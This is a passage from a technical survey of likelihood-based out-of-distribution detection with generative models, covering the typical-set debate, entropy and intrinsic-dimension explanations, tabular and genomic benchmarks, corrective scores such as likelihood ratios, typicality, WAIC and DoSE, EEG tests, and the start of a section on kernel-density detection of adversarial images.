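Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set account. If the true density of CIFAR-10 is positive at house numbers, then the source of CIFAR-10 could produce them, so the two datasets' supports (the sets of inputs their sources can produce) overlap. They find this implausible because they would not expect a source of animal and vehicle photographs to produce a house number, however many samples were drawn, although they concede that nobody can test the assumption.

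They also show that no detector can be perfect when the supports overlap, and that a wrong model of the normal data can detect anomalies better than the right one. They demonstrate the second result by treating a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source. A second Glow, trained on 40,000 of its samples, fitted worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the true density.

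The first of these consequences matters little in practice. Two Gaussians with the same centre, one a tenth as wide as the other, overlap everywhere, but in 3,072 dimensions the squared norm separates their samples almost without error. The second is expected from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, because a wrong model may happen to approximate the optimal likelihood ratio better than the true density does.

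Zhang and colleagues' objection to the typical set itself is harder to answer. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The typical sequences have about 75 heads, so the sequence of 100 heads is not among them, although it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as likely as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of those in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. They conclude that the typical set's small size and high probability cannot justify flagging inputs outside it, because other sets have both properties and exclude different inputs.

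They blame estimation error instead, and even a small error can reverse the ranking. Suppose the normal source produces each of a million inputs with equal probability and never produces any of 10,000 anomalous inputs. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the anomalies gives each of them 10⁻⁶ and each normal input 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every anomaly ranks as more likely than every normal input. The average negative log-likelihood of normal inputs rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256 nats. With 100 anomalous inputs, misplacing 0.01% of the probability has the same effect, and the average rises only to 13.8156. A developer who checked the likelihood of held-out data, or looked at samples, would hardly notice the error.

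In line with this view, they found that PixelCNN++ could learn to assign low likelihoods to particular anomalous images without lowering the likelihoods of normal ones. This means that equally good models without the reversal exist, but ordinary training does not find them.

However, an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a model can be correct to give anomalies higher likelihoods than normal samples. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true source, so that they could compute a lower bound on the true log-density of any image. To make anomalies, they set half of the autoencoder's internal code to zero before generating an image, which moves the code towards the centre of its distribution. The true source gave these anomalies higher likelihoods than normal samples, and so did a PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 normal samples. An energy-based model,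 a type that had sometimes ranked anomalies in the expected order, separated the two groups much less than the true source did, so it was the less accurate model. The experiment proves only that such sources exist, because its anomalies came from the same generator as the normal images, and photographs of house numbers do not.

Whichever side is right, no score will work for every anomaly. Zhang and colleagues proved that scores of single inputs have blind spots, and these remain even when the normal distribution is known exactly. A typicality test has every blind spot that the density score has, because its result depends only on the density. No method can be guaranteed to do better than chance without an assumption about which anomalies will occur.

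### Splitting the gap into entropy and divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that can be written as an identity. As before, let p be the fitted density, p\* the true density of the normal inputs and q the density of the anomalies. The entropy H(q) = −E_q[log q(x)] measures how spread out the anomalies are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q, p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)] measures how badly p describes them, and is zero only if p and q agree. Rearranging the second definition gives

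E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q, p) − H(q)

and the same holds with p\* in place of q. Subtracting one from the other gives the average advantage of normal inputs in log-likelihood:

E_p\*[log p(x)] − E_q[log p(x)] = KL(q, p) − KL(p\*, p) + H(q) − H(p\*)

Even with a perfect model, for which KL(p\*, p) is zero, the advantage is negative whenever the entropy of the normal inputs exceeds that of the anomalies by more than KL(q, p). In the one-dimensional example with anomalies from N(0, 0.01), KL(q, p) is 1.808 nats and the entropy difference is −2.303 nats. They sum to −0.495 nats, the same disadvantage for normal inputs that the curvature formula gave.

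Two groups of scores can differ on average and still overlap heavily, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem added a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality. If the average log-likelihood of anomalies exceeds that of normal inputs by μ, and σ² is the sum of the two variances, then a random anomaly has a higher likelihood than a random normal input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². Repeating the narrow anomalies independently in 3,072 coordinates makes μ about 1,521 and σ about 39, so the AUROC is at most 0.0007. The AUROC in one dimension was 0.06. The mean gap grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the spread grows only with its square root, so the heavy overlap in one dimension becomes an almost complete reversal of the ranking.

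The decomposition also shows that the choice of coordinates affects only the entropies, because an invertible map leaves both divergences unchanged. In the coordinates that make the normal density uniform, for instance, H(p\*) is zero and H(q) equals −KL(q, p), so the advantage vanishes. The claim that photographs have higher entropy than house numbers therefore applies to pixel values and might be false in another representation. A ratio of two models' densities avoids this problem on average, because H(q) appears in both averages and cancels.

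Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the terms. They acknowledge that if the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN were disjoint and the model perfect, KL(q, p) would be infinite and SVHN's house numbers would get infinitely low likelihoods. The house numbers do not get such likelihoods, so model error may be part of the cause, as Zhang and colleagues maintain.

Kim and Yoon came closest to a direct test when they added faint noise to images of house numbers, which restored the expected ranking. They proved that a lower bound on the normal inputs' advantage rises with entropy, which independent noise always increases. But the bound leaves out KL(q, p), which the noise also changes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the change in entropy or the change in KL(q, p) restored the ranking.

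### Thin regions of high density

Kamkari and colleagues explain the reversal through the number of directions in which the data vary, known as the local intrinsic dimension. Points on a sheet of paper have a local intrinsic dimension of 2 and points on a thread have 1, even though both sit in three-dimensional space. Their illustration is a model made of two Gaussians in three dimensions:

- The normal component is a flat disc. It has standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third, and it holds a share 1 − δ of the probability.
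- The anomalous component is a thread far away from the disc. It has standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it holds the remaining share δ.

The ratio of the density at the thread's centre to that at the disc's centre is δσ/((1 − δ)ε). With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the thread is about a thousand times as dense as the disc, yet only one sample in a million comes from it. Probability is roughly density times volume, and a thread has so little volume that a model can make it very dense while giving it almost no probability. If the anomalies varied in more directions than the normal data, giving them a high density would require a noticeable share of the probability, and the model would generate them. This explains the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN if house numbers have the lower intrinsic dimension.

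To test the idea, they estimated the intrinsic dimension around each image from the trained model and flagged images with either a low likelihood or a low intrinsic dimension. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.936 on SVHN, but only from 0.391 to 0.655 on celebrity faces. For a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 0.073 to 0.951 on MNIST. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, it was 0.987 with or without the intrinsic dimension criterion.

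These figures are somewhat optimistic. Many pairs of thresholds give the same FPR, and the reported area uses the pair with the best detection rate at each FPR, which an operator could not identify without examples of anomalies. The SVHN result also depended on a numerical cutoff in the dimension estimate. Two fixed cutoffs gave 0.73 and 0.74, and the higher reported figure required tuning the cutoff to the training data.

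Like Zhang and colleagues' account, this one involves a small region to which the model gives high density but little probability. Kamkari and colleagues nevertheless deny that poor fit is the cause. They found that models often give their own generated images lower likelihoods than they give out-of-distribution images. The model's density is by definition the exact density of the images it generates, so this is a real case in which an exactly known density ranks anomalies wrongly.

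The geometric account does not show that the models fit their data well. The generated images also almost always scored as less likely than the normal photographs, whereas a perfect model would give both the same distribution of scores. Nor does the account explain why house numbers in particular, among images with few directions of variation, fall in the dense region. Kamkari and colleagues explain this by drawing on earlier work suggesting that convolutional flows respond mainly to local correlations between pixels, which many natural images share.

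### Why tables of data rarely show the reversal

Most anomaly detection outside computer vision uses tables, with one row per case and one column per measurement. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, checked how often the reversal occurs in tables. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark, so that they could not favour convenient ones. For each dataset, they trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They compared it with 13 other detectors over ten runs.

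The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858 against 0.836 for the runner-up, and ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. Other methods also did poorly on yeast: eight of the 13 other detectors scored below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.632. The typicality test did worse than plain likelihood on every aggregate measure, which suggests that unusually high densities are seldom the problem in tabular data.

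Kim and colleagues also proposed a formal definition of the reversal, under which most of the other detectors must beat the flow and even the smallest winning margin must be large. No dataset met it. The definition is very strict, since a single detector that beats the flow by a small margin rules out a reversal, and the plain count of one AUROC below 0.5 in 47 is easier to interpret. Another weakness of the comparison is that Kim and colleagues chose every method's settings to maximize its average AUROC on these same datasets, which an operator without labelled anomalies could not do.

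They give two reasons for the difference from images. The first is dimension, as most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. Starting from the entropy decomposition, they proved that when the normal data's excess entropy outweighs the divergence and the features are independent, a lower bound on the normal inputs' advantage falls in proportion to the number of features. To check this, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained flows on those. The AUROCs were:

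| Normal data / anomalies | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Using fewer components made the reversal milder, as expected from the theorem, but did not remove it. Even with 30 components, about as many as a typical table has columns, all three reversed pairs stayed below 0.5. Low dimension alone therefore cannot explain why the reversal doesn't occur in tables.

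The second reason is that columns in a table tend to be less correlated than neighbouring pixels. To measure this indirectly, they divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features. The ratio was 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, compared with 0.39 to 0.81 for four example tables. Of the 28 tables where the flow did not rank in the top two, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but this means little without the same figure for the other 19 tables.

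One of their simulations does not fit any of this. They trained flows on samples from one Gaussian and tested them on another with the same entropy but a different mean. A perfect model would give the normal samples a clearly higher average log-likelihood, with a gap equal to the divergence between the two Gaussians, yet the AUROC drifted towards 0.5 as the dimension grew into the thousands. The effect disappeared when they changed the network's activation function, so the fault must lie in how the flow estimates the density. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for images, though Kim and colleagues did not see the same effect in real data.

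On balance, the study favours the entropy account, with higher dimension making a reversal more severe when anomalies have lower entropy than normal data. The support is indirect because nobody measured the entropies of the normal and anomalous rows. If anomalies in tables are usually more scattered than normal cases, as faulty readings might be, the decomposition predicts no reversal at any dimension, which would explain the results more simply than the number of columns does. The units and codes in a table are as arbitrary as any representation, so Le Lan and Dinh's invariance argument is right that they don't guarantee a correct ranking, but likelihood still did better than chance with them in 46 of these 47 cases.

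## Bacterial genomes and the scores that correct for background

When irrelevant features dominate the likelihood, a detector may do better by estimating their contribution separately and removing it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried this on DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, aiming to recognise fragments from bacteria discovered after the training data's cutoff date.

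The problem matters in medicine because diagnosing infections such as sepsis depends on detecting bacteria in the blood. A classifier trained on known bacteria assigns every DNA fragment to one of them, often with high confidence, even when the fragment comes from something else. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified.

One benchmark, built from 11,672 bacterial genomes in a public database, separates normal from anomalous data by when each genus was discovered. The normal data come from ten genera known before 2011, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. The anomalies come from sixty genera first found between 2011 and 2016, which are used for tuning, and another sixty found later, which are used for the final test. The normal test fragments also come from genomes sequenced after 2016. Every fragment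 is 250 bases (the letters A, C, G and T) long, a common length for sequencing machines. Old and new genera are interspersed on the same family tree, so the anomalies can be close relatives of the normal data.

### Base composition as a confounder

Ren and colleagues fitted an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one letter at a time and predicts the next. It predicted the next base correctly 45% of the time, against 25% by chance. Its negative log-likelihood was a poor anomaly score, with an AUROC of 0.626, though the ranking was not reversed the way it was for house numbers.

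They traced much of the problem to GC-content, the share of bases that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Fragments with more G and C tended to get higher likelihoods, so an unknown bacterium could look normal because of its GC-content alone.

For a rough sense of the size of the effect, suppose a model has learned only that the training bacteria are 60% G and C, so it gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each and A and T 0.2 each. A 250-base fragment with 70% GC-content has 50 more G's and C's than one with 50%. Each replaces an A or T and so adds log(0.3/0.2), or 0.405 nats. The first fragment's log-likelihood is therefore about 20 nats higher, regardless of which genes the fragments contain.

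### Dividing by a background model

Ren and colleagues assume that each position in an input belongs either to a background part, x_B, which follows general statistics such as composition, or to a semantic part, x_S, which contains patterns specific to the normal classes. If the two parts are independent, then

p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S)

Nobody observes which positions belong to which part. They therefore train a second model, p₀, with the same architecture, on corrupted copies of the training data in which each base has a probability μ of being swapped for a random letter. The logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is

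log [p(x)/p₀(x)] = log [p(x_B)/p₀(x_B)] + log [p(x_S)/p₀(x_S)]

If both models describe the background equally well, the first term is zero, leaving only the semantic term. The detector flags inputs with a low ratio, so the anomaly score is log p₀(x) − log p(x). For an autoregressive model, both logarithms are sums over positions, and the background cancels at each position.

In the simplified example, replacing 10% of the bases at random changes the probabilities only slightly, from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.295 and 0.205. The two fragments then differ by about 18 nats under the background model, so their ratios differ by only 2 nats. But a specific run of ten bases survives intact in only 46% of the corrupted copies. The background model learns such patterns less well, so their contribution does not cancel.

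If the training inputs are corrupted too little, the two models are nearly identical and the semantic part cancels along with the background, but too much corruption makes the background model lose the composition as well. On the tuning anomalies, the AUROC was 0.551 at μ = 1% and 0.763 at μ = 20%. Penalizing large weights in the background model, with strength λ, raised the best AUROC to 0.775.

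By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this score is optimal against anomalies that follow p₀, which here are bacteria that resemble randomly mutated versions of the known ones. Assuming that anomalous bacteria follow p₀ is a guess, but a more plausible one than assuming they are spread uniformly over all possible sequences.

On the final test, the ratio raised the AUROC for unknown bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755. The best classifier-based method reached 0.697, and an ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.695. The gains on images were much larger. With PixelCNN++ as the density model, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the confounder was the number of black pixels, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood.

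The genome detector remains weak. If anomalies are the positive class, a threshold that catches 80% of the unknown fragments also flags 47% of the known ones, down from 66% with plain likelihood. Performance varied widely between genera and tended to be worse for close relatives of the training bacteria. The AUROC was 0.904 for *Moorea* but 0.514 for *Leclercia*, the genus nearest to the training data. The ensemble of classifiers reached 0.807 on *Leclercia*.

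### Compressed size as the background

The second model in the ratio can be an ordinary file compressor instead of a neural network. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used one in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They had noticed that image models give the highest likelihoods to the simplest images. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, its likelihood rose steadily until the image was a single colour. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was −0.90 or stronger. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the same bias in rectified flows, a newer kind of continuous-time flow.

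Their score subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood:

s(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here d is the number of values in the image and L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed file in bits per value. A compressed file of k bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so the score is another log-likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model. This assumes that a general-purpose compressor captures the irrelevant regularities of an image but nothing specific to the normal class.

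With the FLIF image compressor and a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 on celebrity faces. Serrà and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free, but the choice of compressor has a large effect. For a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.493 with JPEG2000, 0.841 with PNG and 0.997 with FLIF. An operator could pick the compressor that makes the smallest files, which was almost always FLIF, but JPEG2000 did better than FLIF on SVHN.

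These figures are probably also somewhat high because Serrà and colleagues used the training images as their normal inputs, and training images tend to get unusually low anomaly scores. With Glow and FLIF, the score separated held-out CIFAR-10 photographs from training ones with an AUROC of 0.618, where a good detector should get 0.5.

### Using the same likelihood differently

The typicality test keeps the original model and changes the rule. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* proposes flagging a batch of M inputs when

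|(1/M) Σ s(x_m) − Ĥ| > ε

where s is the negative log-likelihood and Ĥ is its average over the training set, an estimate of the model's entropy. To set ε, the operator repeatedly draws batches of size M from held-out normal data, computes the left-hand side for each, and takes a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile for a 1% FPR. The test assumes that anomalies have an average score noticeably above or below Ĥ.

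Testing batches instead of single inputs makes anomalies much easier to detect. In the one-dimensional example with normal data from N(0, 1) and anomalies from N(0, 0.01), the scores of single normal inputs have a standard deviation of 0.71 nats, while the anomalies average only 0.495 nats below the normal mean. A two-sided test on single inputs at an FPR of 1% still catches none of them. With batches of 100, the standard deviation of the average score falls to 0.07 nats, which puts the anomalies seven standard deviations from the normal mean, and the test catches almost every anomalous batch. However, all inputs in a batch must come from the same source, and an operator screening individual requests cannot arrange this.

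On single images, the two-sided rule improves detection of some unusual inputs but worsens detection of others. When Serrà and colleagues applied it to their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.845 on SVHN but fell from 0.621 to 0.458 on celebrity faces. The rule treats inputs with average likelihood as the most normal, and the faces' likelihoods were close to the CIFAR-10 average.

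WAIC, the ensemble score that Choi and colleagues proposed, uses several independently trained models and flags inputs for which

E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

is low, where the mean and variance run over the models. It assumes that the models agree on normal inputs and disagree on anomalies. (Because it subtracts a variance from a mean, the ranking can depend on the unit. Switching from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08.) In the figures that Serrà and colleagues collected, WAIC scored 1.000 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Others have not matched this with different models. Ren and colleagues got 0.146 from five PixelCNN++ models, and 0.628 on genomes, no real improvement over a single model. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, got 0.332 from five continuous normalizing flows, which move data to noise gradually along smooth paths.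 The variance was about the same for photographs and house numbers. They suspect that their flows give more stable likelihoods than Glow does, which would leave WAIC without the disagreement it needs.

Likelihood regret, proposed by Xiao, Yan and Amit in 2020, asks how much a model could gain by adapting to the input. As Bomatter and colleagues describe it, the detector fine-tunes the model on the single test input, giving new parameters θ′(x), and computes

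s(x) = log p_θ′(x)(x) − log p_θ(x)

The method assumes that fine-tuning a trained model on an input raises the likelihood only a little if the input is normal and a lot if it is an anomaly. The result depends on which parameters can change. In the standard normal example, if fine-tuning can change only the mean, it sets the mean to x and gains x²/2 nats, so the regret ranks inputs exactly as the density does. If it can also shrink the variance, the gain is unlimited for every input. The method is slow because it needs extra optimization steps for each input.

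Density of states estimation, or DoSE, which Morningstar and colleagues introduced in 2021, computes several statistics Tⱼ of each input and fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate kⱼ to the values of each on normal data. The score is

s(x) = −Σⱼ log kⱼ(Tⱼ(x))

For flows, the statistics are the log-likelihood, the noise term and the volume term. DoSE can therefore flag an image of a house number whose volume term is unusually high, without anyone specifying in advance whether high or low values are suspicious. It relies on anomalies having an unusual value for at least one statistic. Adding the log-densities treats the statistics as independent, even though the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two.

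### The corrections on equal terms

Most published figures for these scores come from different density models, so they are weak evidence about which correction is better. Bomatter and colleagues made several of the scores comparable by training one continuous flow per dataset (five for WAIC) and computing each score from it. The last column shows their own method, a test in noise space.

| Normal / anomalies | Likelihood | Compressed size (PNG) | Typicality | WAIC | DoSE | Noise-space test |
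|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.332 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.450 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.449 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

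Compressed size, typicality and WAIC each improve on plain likelihood for two pairs and do worse for the other four. DoSE loses the least performance on the pairs where likelihood already works.

Kim and Yoon ran a second comparison using a residual flow, a type built from invertible residual networks. It includes the likelihood ratio, which the first comparison leaves out, and it tests each pair of datasets in both directions. Fashion-MNIST and MNIST show most clearly how a correction that helps in one direction can do harm in the other:

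| Score | Normal: clothing; anomalies: digits | Normal: digits; anomalies: clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.880 | 0.979 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.972 | 0.087 |
| Compressed size (PNG) | 0.881 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.770 | 0.969 |

The likelihood ratio improves the detection of digits when clothing is the normal data, but when the roles are swapped, it ranks almost every item of clothing as more normal than the digits. The correction for compressed size also fails, and its failure is easier to understand. Clothing takes more bits to compress than digits, so the correction subtracts more from its anomaly score. This helps when the anomalies are simpler than the normal data and hurts when they are more complex, so an operator who doesn't know which kind to expect can't tell whether to apply it.

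The effect of a correction can depend on the flow, even for the same pair of datasets. For celebrity faces against SVHN, subtracting the PNG size lowered the AUROC from 0.179 to 0.077 in the first comparison but raised it from 0.016 to 0.800 in the second. A correction therefore needs testing on the density model that will be used.

Neither comparison covers every score. Kim and Yoon leave out WAIC and DoSE, and likelihood regret appears in neither.

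### Newer scores: similarity and noise space

Kim and Yoon had found that faint noise added to house numbers restores the expected ranking. A working detector does not know which inputs are house numbers, so they add noise to every input and make it stronger for unfamiliar ones:

x′ = x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, ((1 − λ)α)² I)

Here λ, which earlier stood for a weight penalty, is the highest cosine similarity between the input's features and those of any training image, using features from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The strength α is 0.4 throughout, and the score is the negative log-likelihood of x′. The transformation is meant to raise the entropy of dissimilar inputs, which should lower their likelihood if the entropy account is right. The AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and was above 0.92 on all ten pairs.

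The flow seems to contribute little to this. The similarity λ, used alone as a score, did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs and was 0.0003 behind on the tenth. A variant that gives the flow only the noise, without the image, also did slightly better on SVHN, at 0.994. To see whether the flow helps when similarity is less informative, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random values that only moderately separated normal from anomalous inputs. With SVHN as normal and CIFAR-10 as anomalous, the combined score reached 0.816, compared with 0.759 for the random values alone. Plain likelihood, without noise, had reached 0.997 on the same pair. The comparison with the other corrections is also unequal, because none of them uses a classifier trained on a large outside collection of photographs.

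Bomatter and colleagues instead look at where the flow sends an image. If the flow is accurate, a normal CIFAR-10 image maps to 3,072 values that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The likelihood uses only the sum of their squares, together with the volume term. The new method checks two further properties:

- The Anderson-Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the 3,072 values departs from a bell curve.
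- The standard deviation of the values' power spectrum, divided by its mean, measures whether the values are correlated with one another. It should be about 1 for pure noise and is higher when there is a repeating pattern.

The detector converts each of its two statistics to a quantile among calibration inputs and uses the larger quantile as its score. An image that maps to the origin has the highest possible noise density, but the first statistic detects it because 3,072 identical zeros don't resemble draws from a normal distribution.

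In the table above, the method beats all the others on five pairs and is a close third on SVHN against CelebA. It also did best on average on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and snow, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for likelihood, but it did worse than DoSE and typicality on reduced contrast. It gives some ordinary photographs with large plain backgrounds very high scores, because the flow fails to turn those areas into proper noise.

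The method's theoretical justification is weaker than its results. An accurate flow maps the normal data as a whole to Gaussian noise, but this does not determine where it maps any single anomaly. By Le Lan and Dinh's rotation argument, other flows could fit the normal data equally well and map particular anomalies to typical noise. The method works because, empirically, the networks in use tend to leave visible structure from unfamiliar images in the noise.

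Because the score is the larger of two quantiles, a threshold of 0.99 would give an FPR of about 2%, twice the target, if the two statistics were independent. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the calibration set, using one half to compute the quantiles and the other to set the threshold on their maximum. On CIFAR-10, the measured FPR followed the target closely. The bound they prove is much looser. With 5,000 calibration images and a target of 1%, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 16%.

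### Brain recordings

Corrections developed on small photographs may not carry over to other data. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested four of the scores on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a flow on two-second segments from a hospital collection of more than 2,300 people, then altered the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic. These are some of the AUROCs:

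| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Noise-space test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All electrodes in the wrong order | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Measured against a different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
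| Frequencies below 2 Hz filtered out | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |

The first two changes make the signal smoother, and the flow gives smooth signals high likelihoods, as it does simple images. The segments with the highest likelihood in the unaltered data were completely flat. Typicality improves detection of these two changes almost as much as it did for SVHN, but it again does worse than likelihood elsewhere, this time at detecting electrodes in the wrong order. None of the scores detects the mildest filter well.

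The noise-space test is best in every row, but on a second collection of recordings, from a hospital in South Korea, DoSE did better on several changes, including electrodes in the wrong order (0.982 against 0.968).

Bomatter and Gouk also set a threshold, which few of these studies do. They calibrated the noise-space test for an FPR of 1%, but its FPR on normal test segments was 1.5%. The test set contains new patients, and segments from one patient resemble each other, so the calibration data probably hold less information than the same number of independent segments would. At this threshold, the detector rejected about 99.5% of the segments sampled at the wrong rate. A classifier that judges whether a recording is normal was 80.5% accurate on unaltered data and 67.5% accurate when half the data were altered. When the detector rejected suspicious segments, the classifier's accuracy on the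 rest was 80.7%.

### Tuning on anomalies and the false-positive rate

Typicality, WAIC, DoSE and the noise-space test need only normal data, as does compressed size unless the operator uses anomalies to choose the compressor. The likelihood ratio trains its background model on corrupted normal data, but Ren and colleagues used anomalies to choose μ and λ: the bacteria found between 2011 and 2016 for the genome model, letters of the alphabet for the clothing model, and grey versions of the photographs for the CIFAR-10 model. Kim and Yoon chose α = 0.4 from a range where the AUROC levelled off on their test pairs, and suggest choosing it on a separate set of anomalies in practice.

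When real anomalies are not available, simulated ones may be good enough for choosing a detector's settings. Ren and colleagues tried mutated copies of normal inputs. For genomes, these led to the same settings as the real anomalies. For clothing, they favoured settings that reached 0.989 on the simulated anomalies and 0.958 on MNIST digits, but only 0.414 on the letters, which is worse than chance. A developer who had tested only on digits would have missed this failure.

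If the operator fixes the score before computing the threshold from fresh normal inputs, the FPR should be near its target even if the score was tuned on anomalies. Reusing the normal inputs from tuning can make the FPR look lower than it will be in use, because the settings were partly chosen to suit them. The detection rate may hold only for anomalies like those used in tuning.

An FPR quoted at a fixed detection rate differs because the anomalies determine the threshold. The 47% FPR for genomes was measured at the threshold that detects 80% of fragments from one particular set of sixty genera. If that set included more close relatives of the known bacteria, detecting 80% would require a lower threshold and produce more false alarms. A laboratory that has no examples of the unknown bacteria cannot set this threshold.

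## A kernel-density detector for adversarial images

Likelihoods computed from pixels depend heavily on smoothness and other low-level statistics. To detect adversarial images, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues instead estimated a density over the features in a classifier's last hidden layer, the numbers from which its final layer computes the class probabilities (*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, 2017).

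They started from the common belief that natural images fill only a thin region of pixel space, called the data manifold. If a small change to a picture of a dog makes a classifier label it a cat, it is still not a picture of a cat, so they expected the altered image to lie off the manifold. They also expected each class to occupy a simpler region in the last hidden layer than in pixel space, which makes its density easier to estimate.

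### The two scores

Suppose the classifier assigns image x to class t. The density score compares the features of x with those of the training images of class t:

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²/σ²)

The sum runs over the set X_t of training images in class t, φ(x) is the feature vector and σ is the bandwidth. The anomaly score is −log K(x). The formula omits a normalizing constant, which does not affect the ranking. The minus sign in the exponent makes training images contribute less the further they are from x. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, print the formula without the minus sign, which would give the most remote images the highest densities.

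The detector sums over training images from the predicted class, so it compares a dog that the classifier calls a cat with training cats. Feinman and colleagues tracked the densities of a few handwritten digits as an attack altered them in small steps. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. They expected an adversarial image to move towards the wrong class's region without quite reaching it.

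An image that ends up very close to that region would get a normal density, so they added a second score based on dropout. Dropout switches off random hidden units during training. If it stays on afterwards, the classifier's output varies from run to run, and the variation indicates how uncertain the classifier is:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ

Here ŷᵢ is the vector of class probabilities in run i, ȳ is the average over all runs, and T is 50. U(x) is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, so it is zero if every run gives the same output.

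A logistic regression combines the two scores. Unlike most detectors described so far, it has to be trained on examples of attacks, and Feinman and colleagues tested it on the same kinds of attack they trained it on.

The two scores can give conflicting results. When an attack on CIFAR-10 continued well past the first error, 98.8% of the adversarial images had a lower density than their originals, but only 4.0% had a higher uncertainty, because the classifier had become more consistent in its wrong answer.

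### Noisy images as normal inputs

Feinman and colleagues also made a randomly altered copy of each test image, with a change the same size as the adversarial one, and counted these noisy copies as normal. Noisy images are unusual, but the classifier still labels most of them correctly; its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.6% to 79.2%. Including them tests whether the detector can distinguish adversarial changes from harmless ones. If all the normal inputs were clean, a detector that flagged every altered image would score well, even though in use it would also flag photographs from a poor camera.

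The combined detector's AUROCs were:

| Dataset | One-step attack (FGSM) | Iterated, stopped at first error (BIM-A) | Iterated further (BIM-B) | Few pixels changed (JSMA) | Carlini-Wagner attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.926 |
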